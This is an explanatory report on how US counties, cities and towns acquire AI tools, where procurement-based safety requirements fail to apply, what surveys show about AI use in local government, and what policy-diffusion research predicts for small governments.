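# How Local Governments Adopt AI and Where Safety Requirements Take Hold

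## How do local governments buy technology, and what would an AI safety requirement ask of them?

Local governments in the United States are the counties, cities, townships, school districts and special districts that provide most everyday public services, such as policing, schools, water, roads, building permits and elections. Each has its own budget and authority to buy, so a county and a school district inside it can sign separate contracts for the same software. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), and because few can build it, they mostly buy it from private vendors, under the same purchasing rules they use for pencils and school buses. Whether an AI safety rule changes anything in a town hall or a sheriff's office depends largely on those purchasing rules and on whether anyone there has the time and knowledge to apply them.

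### How many there are, and how small

The Census Bureau counts every government in the country every five years. Its latest full count, the 2022 Census of Governments, found 90,837 local governments. *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) gives that figure alongside an annual update for 2025, which found 91,438.

| Type of local government | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
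| Counties | 3,031 | 3,031 |
| Cities, towns and villages | 19,491 | 19,489 |
| Townships | 16,214 | 16,184 |
| Independent school districts | 12,546 | 12,535 |
| Special districts | 39,555 | 40,199 |
| Total | 90,837 | 91,438 |

Special districts, the largest group, usually provide one service or a few, such as libraries, water or fire protection. New ones in Colorado, Florida, Nebraska and Texas account for the growth since 2022. The bureau counts a body as a government only if it has substantial autonomy, so it leaves out about 1,300 school systems that cities, counties or states run as their own agencies.

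Most of these governments are very small. Regional figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Holds Steady in Midsized Cities Amid Widespread Slowdown* (2026) add up to 19,483 cities and towns, of which 14,624, or three quarters, have fewer than 5,000 residents. Only 91 have 250,000 or more. According to the bureau's *Latest City and Town Population Estimates of the Decade* (2020), almost 42 percent of the places under 5,000, or roughly 6,200, had fewer than 500 people. Counties are larger, but 2,108 of 3,069 have under 50,000 residents and 720 have under 10,000, according to the National Association of Counties' *The County Landscape Executive Summary* (2024).

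Nearly 90 percent of Pennsylvania's 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents, according to *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026). The national share is only slightly lower, at about 84 percent of incorporated places in 2020 census figures from the National League of Cities (2024). In the Pennsylvania boroughs and townships that Silva and colleagues describe, a handful of employees do everything from procurement to payroll. Many such places are low-capacity governments, meaning that they have too few technical, legal or purchasing staff to assess a product themselves. Size is only a proxy for capacity, because a rich suburb of 8,000 can hire a good consultant, while a poor county of 80,000 may not be able to.

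### Who runs a county's technology

In most counties, a central information technology (IT) office led by a chief information officer or IT director runs the network and the large shared systems. This was true of about 91 percent of the counties surveyed for NACo's *2026 County CIO Insights* (2026). Forty-eight percent of the counties have ten or fewer full-time people supporting county IT, and 53 percent spend less than a tenth of their IT budget on innovation and the rest on maintenance. The respondents were chief information officers and other IT executives, who may not see everything that happens in offices they don't control.

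County voters elect more than 18,500 officers who do not answer to the county's IT director, including sheriffs, clerks, assessors, coroners and district attorneys. The county board usually controls their budgets, but the officers run their own offices. In El Dorado County, California, a civil grand jury, which is a panel of residents that examines local government, found separate IT departments for the county, the sheriff and the district attorney, each with its own data center and its own purchasing. According to the El Dorado County Grand Jury's *Time to Reboot County Technology Leadership with a Chief Info Officer* (2025), the district attorney grew tired of waiting for the county to move to Microsoft 365 and set up a separate installation. The sheriff's office won approval for more than $800,000 of data storage without discussing it with the other two departments. The jurors were arguing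 for a stronger central office, so they had reason to emphasize the disorder, but the basic facts about who buys what don't depend on their view.

State law determines how much control a county board has over the software its officers use, and the limits on that control can make AI harder to regulate. In Hood County, Texas, the county board voted to move all county offices to software from Tyler Technologies, over the objections of the justices of the peace, who preside over the lowest courts. The Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. KP-0429* (2023) concluded that the board's power over budgets and contracts lets it choose a system that the officer who must use it dislikes, but that the board may not tell that officer which features to use. The opinion is advisory, it concerns records systems, and other states divide these powers differently. By its reasoning, a Texas county board could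 decline to buy a records system that includes AI, but could not order a justice of the peace to leave the AI switched off once the system was in place.

Outside firms make up the remainder. NACo reports that smaller counties rely more on generalist staff and external providers. Many small towns outsource most of their IT to a managed service provider, a company that looks after networks, devices and software for a fee. An expert interviewed by the trade magazine StateTech (2024) urged small cities to keep at least one IT administrator on staff. Without one, he said, talks with the provider become "more like a sales conversation as opposed to a service conversation." This is a serious problem for safety because the firm advising the town on a product may also be selling it.

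### From need to contract

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is the best account of how cities buy AI. It draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Only three of them worked in what the researchers class as small cities, those with under 200,000 residents, though more than 98 percent of American cities and towns are that size. This section therefore describes the process at its fullest, as carried out by places with purchasing departments.

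Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions that residents now ask by calling 311, its non-emergency number. A full solicitation begins when the department works out what it needs and what it can spend. In some cities the department must then get an IT review, while in others IT only offers advice, and departments such as the police may go ahead without asking. Staff then publish a request for proposals (RFP), which sets out the city's needs, the outcomes it expects and the questions vendors must answer. Vendors submit proposals by a deadline.

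The city then scores the vendors. In one evaluation that a procurement specialist showed the researchers, ten employees each gave every vendor between 1 and 15 points on several criteria, such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The ten then met, compared scores and picked three vendors for a live demonstration. IT staff commonly review security, ease of use and fit with existing systems. They seldom check whether the product works, because ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, and buyers assume the programmer got them right. This is a poor assumption for AI systems that learn their rules from data.

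Once the city has chosen a winner, the two sides negotiate a contract, usually starting from their lawyers' templates. They settle the price and the term, who owns the data, what security the vendor must maintain, and who pays if a resident sues over biased results. Some city councils vote on every contract, while others never see them. Details overlooked at this stage can cause problems later. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Staff normally can't use the system until the contract is signed, because vendors keep it behind a paywall. Three of the employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed regretted terms they had agreed to before the harms showed up. Deployment, training and monitoring come last.

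A safety requirement can enter this sequence as a question in the RFP, a line on the scorecard or a clause in the contract. But much buying skips the sequence. Staff may buy without a full solicitation when the price is below a set limit, called a cost threshold, and they often use a government purchasing card. Governments can also use a cooperative contract, which a purchasing cooperative has already negotiated with a supplier for many governments to use. Buying under a contract that another government or a cooperative has already awarded is called piggybacking.

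### The tools at issue

Researchers and city officials tend to define AI broadly. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local officials, counts any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. This includes general chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which employees use to draft letters and summarize documents. It also includes programs that transcribe meetings, chatbots that answer residents, and software that checks permit applications against the building code. In policing, it includes license plate readers, gunshot detectors, facial recognition and programs that draft police reports. In social services, it includes tools that help decide who gets benefits or a caseworker's attention.

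AI tools vary greatly in how much harm they can do. A poor meeting summary wastes staff time, but a false face match can lead to the arrest of the wrong person. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies that San José founded in 2023, recommends sorting tools by whether the affected person can opt out and how severe the harm could be, so that reviewers with little time can focus on police and benefits tools.

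### Three levels of safety requirement

A safety requirement is a condition that is meant to prevent harm from an AI model, product or use and that someone can check or enforce. Ethical principles on a city's website qualify only if someone can reject a purchase or stop a use because of them.

A model-level requirement falls on the developer of the underlying model, which may power hundreds of different products. For example, a rule might require the developer of a language model to test, before release, how easily users can talk it into helping with a crime, and to give the results to a regulator. Local governments cannot do this testing themselves. Vendors often refused to give even the larger cities in the interviews access to models or training data. A township could limit its purchases to products whose underlying models someone else has tested, if it can find out which model each product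 uses.

The vendor is responsible for the product the government buys, which has its own data, settings and interface. Governments typically require evidence that the product is accurate. The best-known American form for this is the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions. Vendors use it to state what data they trained the system on, how they tested it and how well it scored. It has become one of the most widely adopted forms of its kind in state and local purchasing, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), the first empirical study of completed FactSheets. A product can perform badly even if the underlying model is good. Eslami and colleagues give the example of a camera system for finding potholes, which might work well in neighborhoods with newly paved roads and badly elsewhere. A completed form protects people only if the city makes adequate answers a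 condition of the sale and has someone who can judge them. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for performance figures and then did not know whether they were good.

A requirement on use binds the government itself. The standard example is human review, in which a caseworker must examine the file, not just the software's recommendation, before the agency denies a benefit. Such a rule is attractive to a government with little bargaining power because it does not need a vendor's cooperation. But research in cognitive science, which Eslami and colleagues summarize, has found that people over-rely on AI outputs even when the outputs are wrong, so a caseworker with a heavy load may approve whatever the software recommends and still comply with the rule.

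The levels depend on one another. One city in the interviews wrote a better policy on where to fly its autonomous drones because the vendor had been open about where they performed poorly. Without honest evidence about the product, the city would have had to guess when writing the rule on its use.

### How a requirement ends up reaching nobody

The change the interviewed cities considered most often was adding AI questions and clauses to their RFP and contract templates. Those additions matter only when there is an RFP or a negotiation. When an employee buys a subscription under the cost threshold, the city accepts the vendor's standard terms of service. When it piggybacks, it often takes the existing contract without renegotiating it. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI comes in by routes like these and so escapes most attempts at reform. They base this on interviews with 19 people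 rather than a count of purchases, so the exact share is unknown, but the interviewees' stories fit the claim. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool whose maker had no proper consent for the data it collected, which put residents' information at risk. A data ownership clause could not have helped because there was no contract to put it in. Gifts pose the same problem, as when Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free.

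Other requirements fail because of timing. A vendor may add an AI feature to software that a government has used for years, under a contract that neither side has reopened. A requirement may also bind the wrong office. According to the grand jury's description, a policy that El Dorado County's IT department adopted for its own purchases would not have covered the district attorney's separate systems. A town with no IT staff can copy a model clause and still have nobody to read the vendor's response.

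Even a working review process may lack the power to block a purchase. In one city, where official policy made AI review mandatory, an IT director asked a vendor for basic performance information, was told it was proprietary, and refused the purchase. Reviewers in other cities could only advise, and many purchases went through even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

Three of the seven cities responded by setting up an AI review separate from the formal purchasing steps, so that free and cheap tools would be reviewed too. The review worked best where purchases already went through one place. An IT analyst in one of these cities was fairly confident of catching any AI system because her city had built the review into an online purchasing system it had used for years. Few of the other cities had anything that centralized, and their IT staff typically got involved only after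 a formal solicitation had begun.

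## How many local governments use AI, and how does it get in?

There is no census of AI in American local government. The available surveys asked different people different questions, and their headline figures range from 5 to 95 percent. Together, they suggest that roughly half to two-thirds of local government employees use AI at work, while far fewer of their employers have formally adopted it. Most tools also seem to get in without a full solicitation. The evidence for that is thinner because it comes mainly from interviews, though a Japanese count of contracts supports the same conclusion.

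### The surveys side by side

*Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* reports the results of a survey that ICMA, the professional association of city and county managers, ran in April and May 2024. Chief administrators or their deputies answered for most of the 635 local governments that responded. That summer, the Public Technology Institute surveyed more than 200 local government IT executives, and American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* (2024) reports their answers.

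Most later American surveys went to employees. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,362 public workers in ten countries, surveyed in March 2025. Of these, 950 were American, and a third of the Americans worked in local government. MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed about 2,000 state and local employees across the United States, and ICMA (2026) published the results in the February issue of its magazine. The *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026), from the state's association of counties (NYSAC), covers 299 employees of 29 counties. A contractor compiled it with help from generative AI. Silva and colleagues received 35 responses, mostly from senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 people.

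Two foreign surveys are useful for comparison. The Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025) draws on 104 of England's 317 councils. *Status of Introduction of Generative AI in Local Governments* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, draws on answers from all 1,788 of the country's prefectures and municipalities, collected through the ministry's official query system.

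| Survey | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMA | April–May 2024 | 635 US local governments | AI a high priority: 5.4%; a low priority: 48.3%; organization-wide AI policy: 9.0% |
| American City & County | July–August 2024 | More than 200 US local IT executives | "Not prepared at all" to use AI safely: 38% |
| Local Government Association | December 2024–February 2025 | 104 English councils | Using or exploring AI: 95% |
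| Esnaashari and colleagues | March 2025 | 950 US public workers | Have used generative AI at work: 70%; say employer has adopted AI: 32% |
| Japan's ministry | October 2025 | All 1,788 Japanese local governments | Have adopted generative AI, outside the prefectures and largest cities: 45.6% |
| NYSAC | December 2025–January 2026 | 299 employees of 29 New York counties | Use generative AI: 63% |
| MissionSquare, in ICMA | Published February 2026 | About 2,000 US state and local employees | Use AI tools at work: 46%; use them daily: 17% |
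| Silva and colleagues | 2026 | 35 staff of small Pennsylvania governments | Use generative AI at least monthly: two-thirds; have no policy on it: most |

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a survey counts employees or governments. If ten of a town's 50 employees draft letters with free ChatGPT accounts, a survey of employees would put AI use at 20 percent. A town manager asked whether the town uses AI might say yes or no, depending on whether she counted the letters. If asked whether the town had adopted AI, she would say no.

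Esnaashari and colleagues asked the same people about their own AI use and their employer's adoption, so the gap between the two can't come from a difference in samples. Seventy percent of the American respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 32 percent said their organization had adopted AI of any kind. Among Americans in public safety, 59 percent had used some form of AI and 27 percent reported adoption by their employer. The researchers conclude that workers are leading and employers are following. That description is hard to dispute, though neither employees nor managers know everything that goes on. One city employee told Johnson and colleagues that the city had never bought anything related to AI, but coworkers said it had. According to ICMA's *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*, between 15 and 20 percent of the MissionSquare respondents did not know whether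 their employer regulated or prohibited AI. Some governments therefore probably look like non-adopters because the person who answered didn't know about their AI use.

Self-selection pushes most of the figures up. People interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, and governments with spare staff are more likely to answer any survey. In England, 47 percent of metropolitan districts, which are large urban councils, answered the Local Government Association's survey, compared with 24 percent of the smaller district councils. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. They did not weight the results, and they warn that their respondents may be more comfortable with technology than public workers in general. New York's 299 respondents average about ten per county, so a few enthusiasts could shift a county's result.

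MissionSquare's 46 percent is the lowest of the employee figures, partly because it counts only current use. The 70 percent from Esnaashari and colleagues includes people who tried generative AI and stopped. Across all the countries in their study, 74 percent had used some kind of AI and 63 percent still did. For ordinary local employees, a figure closer to MissionSquare's is probably the safer estimate.

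The English figure of 95 percent covers every council that was "using or exploring" AI, including some that had not deployed anything. Of all respondents, 52 percent said they were just starting out with AI, and only 21 percent chose one of the top two levels, which describe councils making real use of AI or leading their peers. The figure also combines answers from two different times. Seventy-four councils had answered an earlier version of the survey, and the association kept the old answers of those that did not update them, about 31 of the 104 respondents.

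ICMA's results also combine very different uses. About 49 percent of the governments that answered its question on current uses reported at least one. The most common category, at 19 percent, was water and wastewater, in which ICMA included smart meters and automatic leak detection. Managers wrote in other uses, such as drafting press releases, editing letters and preparing grant applications. A town with smart meters and a town where the clerk uses a chatbot both count as users, though their safety concerns have little in common.

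Only about a third of ICMA's respondents gave AI a high or moderate priority, so at least one government in six was using AI while giving it low priority or none. In these governments, leaders were not pushing for AI. Silva and colleagues found much the same in Pennsylvania two years later, where the largest group of respondents, around two-fifths, described their leaders' position as neutral or unclear.

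ICMA's survey is also two and a half years old, and the few repeated surveys show rapid growth in AI use. Esnaashari and colleagues found that the share of public workers in the United Kingdom who use generative AI rose from 22 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in March 2025. ICMA's 5.4 percent is best read as a record of how managers felt in the spring of 2024.

In spring 2024, 9 percent of the governments ICMA surveyed had an organization-wide AI policy or strategy. A few months later, 53 percent of the IT executives surveyed by the Public Technology Institute said they were developing policies and frameworks. By January 2026, NYSAC counted 18 New York counties with an AI policy. Some of the increase is real, and some comes from whom the surveys reached, since a government with an IT executive is already better equipped than most. Having a policy also does not mean that staff know about it.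 NYSAC reports that only a fraction of the counties with policies had trained their employees, and 62 percent of MissionSquare's respondents had received no AI training from their employer.

### How much does size matter?

None of the American reports in the table breaks down AI use by population. *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (2026), a Route Fifty commentary by the business dean Alton Henley, cites ICMA's 2024 survey as showing that 92 percent of places under 5,000 people used AI, based on 12 responses. That figure is unreliable. The count of 12 is hard to reconcile with ICMA's own summary, which puts about a tenth of its 635 respondents, or roughly 60, in places under 2,500, and 12 voluntary responses would prove little in any case, as Henley himself says. He is right more broadly that professional associations survey their members, that most small towns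 are not members, and that many have no manager to receive the email.

A survey could fill this gap. Seventy-two percent of Michigan's local jurisdictions answered the *Spring 2026 Michigan Public Policy Survey* (2026), run by CLOSUP, a University of Michigan center. Its listed topics include data centers but not the governments' own use of AI. Henley estimates that a national study with a sample drawn from the Census of Governments would cost about $200,000 and take nine months.

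Japan has the clearest data on size. Its ministry has asked every local government about generative AI for three years, and the figures below combine its latest results with those in its 2024 and 2025 reports.

| Share that has adopted generative AI | December 2023 | December 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefectures (47) | 51.1% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Designated cities (20) | 40.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
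| All other municipalities (1,721) | 9.4% | 29.9% | 45.6% |

Prefectures are regional governments, and designated cities are large cities with extra powers. Designated cities were about four times as likely as ordinary municipalities to have adopted generative AI in late 2023 and about twice as likely in late 2025, but the gap grew from 31 to 54 percentage points. Ordinary municipalities are roughly two years behind, since their 2025 adoption rate of 45.6 percent is close to that of prefectures and designated cities at the end of 2023.

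The data are a limited guide to the United States for two reasons. The bottom row combines sizable cities with villages, which hides any trend by size among the smaller municipalities. Japanese municipalities are also much larger on average than American cities and towns, because Japan has more than a third of the US population but fewer than a tenth as many municipalities. Few Japanese municipalities are as small as an American borough of 800 people.

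The ministry counted only services that a government uses as organization-wide policy. It left out use by individuals or single teams, and use by individuals may hardly depend on the government's size. The two-thirds of Silva and colleagues' respondents who use generative AI every month work in places of 5,000 to 20,000 people, and the figure for employees of New York counties is 63 percent. In *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, a large share of them from rural towns and villages, and concluded that many of these governments already use consumer AI tools. The samples are tiny and the respondents volunteered, so it is only a hypothesis that size matters little for individual use, but it is plausible because opening a chatbot in a browser takes no IT department.

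Over half of the Pennsylvania respondents said their workplace had rolled out enterprise tools such as Microsoft Copilot, which fits poorly with the idea of a steep drop in formal adoption. Self-selection may explain this. Another possible explanation is that small governments can adopt this kind of AI without much capacity, because the vendor already supplies their email and word processing.

### How Johnson and colleagues traced the routes

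Local governments get almost all of this AI from outside. Five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not build their own AI, and none of the cities in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) develops complex systems entirely in-house. About 35 percent of MissionSquare's respondents use applications custom-developed for their organization, but vendors can do the customizing.

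Surveys of AI use rarely cover how a tool came into use. Johnson and colleagues asked about this in interviews. They started with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more, and the first interviewees in each city suggested colleagues. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, each person described how their city would buy AI. The researchers compared these accounts with the cities' procurement handbooks and AI policies where they could get them. Their finding that most AI bypasses the full solicitation is based on these accounts.

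Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, and the researchers acknowledge that large cities' practices probably do not represent most local governments. In each city, someone also knew an academic who studies AI. Both biases probably make the study understate how much AI local governments acquire without a solicitation, because towns without purchasing staff run few solicitations of any kind. However, the interviewers asked directly whether AI came in through research partnerships, foundations, donations or free tools, which encouraged interviewees to mention those routes.

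The closest thing to a count of purchases comes from Japan. The ministry asked governments that had adopted generative AI, were testing it or planned to adopt it what kind of agreement covered each service. They reported 741 uses under the provider's standard terms of service, which a customer accepts by signing up, and 616 under individual contracts or similar arrangements, so 55 percent were under terms the buyer did not negotiate. The full share is surely higher, because the ministry excluded staff members' private use. The figure agrees with Johnson and colleagues' claim, but it is a rough check because it covers only generative AI and an individual contract can be awarded without a competition.

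### Free accounts and small purchases

An employee who opens a free chatbot account accepts the consumer terms without buying anything, so the purchasing office doesn't see it and none of the reviews described earlier takes place. At most, the IT department sees that staff visited the site, but not what they typed there. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a British study of AI in the public sector, described an increase of "significantly over a thousand users a month" in a council's traffic to ChatGPT. Other participants said that council staff used it secretly and pasted in sensitive internal case notes, against national guidance.

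The share of US local government employees who use free accounts for work is uncertain. Of the New York county employees who use generative AI, 79 percent use ChatGPT, but NYSAC's published figures do not separate free accounts from paid ones. More than a quarter of Silva and colleagues' respondents, or about ten people, used free personal accounts for work, though most workplaces in the group had supplied an enterprise tool. Providing an approved tool may therefore not end the use of free ones. The risk is clearer, because NYSAC reports that 63 percent of its respondents handle confidential data and that 57 percent of those use generative AI without clear guardrails.

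A government can still control this route by restricting its own devices. Sixteen percent of the English councils blocked text generators such as ChatGPT on their equipment, and 62 percent allowed them with conditions. Twenty-eight percent had no policy for AI on corporate devices. Blocking a tool requires no contract or vendor cooperation, but it covers only the council's own equipment, so an employee can get around it with a personal phone.

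Paid tools below the cost threshold leave more of a trace. The department that buys the tool knows about it, and whoever checks the purchasing-card statement eventually will too, but the IT office may not. An IT leader whom Johnson and colleagues call Adrian said it was hard even to know about purchases under his city's threshold until after they had happened: "It's not routed through a centralized control mechanism." In cities like his, these purchases skip both the solicitation and the IT review. Another city requires employees to open an IT ticket before getting any new software, whatever the price.

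A procurement director in the study said that cities use cost thresholds to "triage risk", assuming that the most expensive projects are the riskiest. This rule is reasonable for road resurfacing but works badly for AI, because a tool that handles residents' medical details may cost nothing. One city in the study ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. In Japan, the most common cost entered for adopting a generative AI service was zero yen, with 705 entries, but that count is inflated because the ministry told governments to enter zero if they did not yet know the cost.

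### AI that arrives inside software already in use

When a vendor adds an AI feature to software under an existing contract, the government usually has nothing to buy, so the purchasing office has no request to process and the council has no contract to vote on. IT staff may learn of the change from the vendor's release notes or from an employee who notices a new button. The software was reviewed once, possibly years ago, but without the AI feature.

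Six of the 19 people Johnson and colleagues interviewed described struggling to switch off AI features in software their cities depended on, and several more described other problems with AI that vendors had added under existing contracts. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker.

Buyers elsewhere also find these features hard to see. Of 67 English councils that were paying suppliers for AI tools or were about to, 61 percent said that understanding how AI is embedded in a product was a moderate or great barrier. Only 27 percent of all responding councils required suppliers to declare whether they used AI in the goods or services they delivered, and another 22 percent asked informally. A quarter of the councils that asked, formally or informally, still could not estimate what share of their contracts involved AI.

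Local governments in Japan reported 153 uses of Microsoft Copilot, and in 35 of these Copilot came bundled with office software. The ministry advises treating the 35 as a rough figure because many governments left the relevant cost question blank. Its survey did not count AI features that a government has but does not use, so it does not show how many governments have features that staff could start using right away.

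AI features added to existing software may be the route that matters most for low-capacity governments. Free accounts and card purchases depend on an employee seeking out AI, but an added feature reaches every customer of the software, including a borough whose clerk has never thought about AI. No survey yet measures this directly.

### Gifts and pilots

Cities also receive AI from universities, foundations and companies. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* says cities usually obtain AI through off-the-shelf purchases or partnerships with universities, nonprofits and philanthropic initiatives. In many places a gift counts as a purchase below the cost threshold because its price is zero. Gifts also involve no competitive bidding, and departments other than the one that accepts a gift may not know about it.

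Local rules can close this gap. An IT manager in a large city told Johnson and colleagues that her city sends anything involving a vendor through a central procurement review, regardless of the amount of money. This includes gifts, because even an in-kind donation comes with a scope of work and a contract.

A pilot, in which a government tries a product for a limited time, often at little or no cost, is supposed to leave the government free to say no. Large governments in Japan seem to seldom do so, at least with generative AI. In December 2023, 21 prefectures and 10 designated cities were running pilots, and by October 2025 all 31 had adopted generative AI. Some may have adopted a different product from the one they tested, and perhaps the pilots simply went well. Still, a safety review that waited for the full purchase would in these cases have come after the government had in effect decided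 to adopt.

### Borrowed contracts and full solicitations

Piggybacking is more visible than the other shortcuts because it involves a written contract and usually a substantial sum. But employees in many of the cities told Johnson and colleagues that purchases by alternative routes did not have to go through the procurement department. A government that piggybacks scores no competing proposals and often does not renegotiate, so it relies on whatever questions the first buyer or the cooperative asked. There is no good count of AI bought this way. About a third of the AI use that MissionSquare's respondents described involved tools from another government, an association or a regional body, but that category includes software that a neighboring government built and shared, which is not piggybacking.

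More people see an AI purchase made through a full solicitation than through any other route. Purchasing staff, the city's lawyers and usually the IT department all review it, but they may not ask about risks specific to AI. One interviewee's team bought an AI chatbot through its city's process without considering that it might give false answers, and the interviewee said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Some interviewees were overseeing their city's first AI solicitation at the time of their interviews.

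Johnson and colleagues are counting tools when they claim that most AI avoids this process, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a citywide gunshot detection system. The bypass would matter much less if the systems that can do the most harm were also expensive enough to need a solicitation, because a city could then reasonably concentrate on its few large contracts. Price probably does bring some dangerous systems into the formal process. But Palantir's policing software in New Orleans was free, and many of the chatbots into which British council staff have pasted case notes appear to be free too. A handful of the Pennsylvania respondents mentioned using AI for surveillance and identification, and most of the responding governments have no policy on generative AI.

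## What does research on the spread of policies and technologies predict for small governments?

Since the 1960s, political scientists have studied policy diffusion, the process by which one government's adoption of a policy changes the likelihood that others will adopt it. This research is a much better guide to how local governments adopt rules about AI than to how they adopt AI tools. It suggests that small governments will adopt AI rules late, will often copy them from a larger neighbor, and will respond to state law about as strongly as big cities do.

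### Four reasons to follow another government

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested four explanations of why city officials act on what other governments have done. One is learning, in which officials adopt a policy after seeing it work elsewhere. Another is economic competition, in which they worry about losing business to other cities. A town that bans smoking in restaurants may lose diners to the next town, so its council may wait until the next town acts too.

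Officials imitate when they copy another city's policy because they want their own city to resemble that city, whether or not the policy worked. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

Coercion comes from a higher level of government. In the smoking study, a state coerces its cities by passing its own law, which leaves them less reason to pass one, or by preempting them, which means forbidding local laws on the subject. Both lower local adoption. But a higher government can also raise adoption, as Congress did when it threatened to withhold highway money from states that kept a low drinking age. Most discussion of state AI mandates assumes coercion that raises adoption, which the smoking study did not measure.

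Scholars disagree about which mechanisms belong on the list. Gilardi (2016) finds a consensus on learning, competition and emulation (imitation), but not coercion. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, accept that the four are standard but call them a "patchy set". A practical problem is that one event can set off several mechanisms at once. When a city restricts smoking in restaurants, officials in neighboring cities gain a lesson and an example to copy, and have less reason to fear losing diners.

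### What the smoking laws showed

Shipan and Volden followed the 675 US cities that had at least 50,000 residents in 2000. For each year from 1975 to 2000, they recorded whether a city passed its first restriction on smoking in government buildings, its first on smoking in restaurants, and its first on young people's access to cigarettes. They could not observe officials' motives, so they chose a measurable proxy for each mechanism. Then they estimated how much each proxy changed the odds that a city would adopt a law in a given year, first separately and then together.

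| Mechanism | What the researchers measured | Change in odds, tested alone | Change in odds, tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Ten points more of the state's population living under a similar local law | +49% | +38% |
| Economic competition | One standard deviation more people in nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own population | −33% | −26% |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city already has the law | About three times as high | +58% |
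| Coercion | The state has its own law | −26% | −29% |
| Coercion | The state forbids local laws | −94% | −94% |

The last column converts the coefficients of their combined model into the same units as the other columns. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In an average year, a city that lacked one of these laws had about a 1.5 percent chance of passing it. A 49 percent increase in the odds raises that chance to only about 2.2 percent, so even a strong influence takes years to show.

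When Shipan and Volden tested the mechanisms together, the effect of imitation shrank the most. Much of what looked like copying a bigger neighbor turned out to be learning from cities across the state, including that neighbor. The remaining imitation effect was brief. When they looked at what other cities had done two years earlier, the imitation effect fell by nearly half and the learning effect by less than a quarter.

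The influence of other cities' laws depended on city size. If the nearest bigger city had a law, the odds of adoption rose by 59 percent in a city of 50,000 and by 34 percent in a city of 500,000, and the effect fell to zero at about 1.2 million. The effect of learning from other cities grew with size. Each additional percent of the state's population under similar laws raised the odds by 3.2 percent in the smaller city and 4.7 percent in the larger. Shipan and Volden attribute this difference to the larger and more professional staffs of big cities. Fear of losing business to a neighbor of equal size stopped affecting adoption at about 147,000 residents.

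State laws, by contrast, deterred large and small cities about equally. Some local officials saw a state law coming and acted first. North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass their own smoking rules before its preemption law took effect, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

The study is good evidence for cities of 50,000 or more, but those are only about 3 or 4 percent of American municipalities. It left out smaller places because their data were scarcer and less reliable, and it did not cover counties, school districts or special districts. Its formula also can't simply be applied to smaller towns. It predicts that a bigger neighbor's example raises the odds of adoption by 62 percent for a town of 5,000, almost the same as the 59 percent for a city of 50,000, though the city has a planning staff and a lawyer on call and the town may have only a part-time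 clerk. Small towns may copy more than this because they have few other options, or less because their staff don't have time.

Smoking laws also suit the theory unusually well. Cities seldom repealed them, and later research found that they reduced smoking, so officials who watched other cities could learn from a policy that worked. Shipan and Volden acknowledge that it would be harder to say what cities learn from one another without clear evidence of success. Few city AI policies have a record of results, so much of what looks like learning in the early years of AI rules is probably imitation.

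### Late adopters and lookalikes

The sociologist Everett Rogers supplied the most familiar terms for early and late adopters in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He assumed that adoption times follow a bell curve and divided adopters by their distance from the average time. The first 2.5 percent are innovators, the next 13.5 percent early adopters, the following 34 percent the early majority, the next 34 percent the late majority, and the last 16 percent laggards. In his account, most people ask someone like them who has tried a new thing rather than studying it closely themselves. Each wave of adopters therefore reassures the next, and the total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve over time. Shipan and Volden found this pattern in the smoking laws, which spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

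The categories describe more than they explain, since 16 percent of adopters are laggards by definition, however quickly everyone moves. But Rogers also thought late adopters tended to have fewer resources and to rely on people near them, which suggests that small governments will tend to adopt late. This matches early studies of American states and cities, in which the leaders were larger, wealthier and more cosmopolitan.

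In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of a 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) examined why organizations in the same field come to look alike. Powell had noticed students changing from colorful clothes into muted business clothes before job interviews, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. He and DiMaggio described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organization depends on. Mimetic pressure leads managers who are unsure what to do to copy organizations that seem to know. Normative pressure comes through the professions, because people with the same training and associations bring the same ideas of good practice to different employers.

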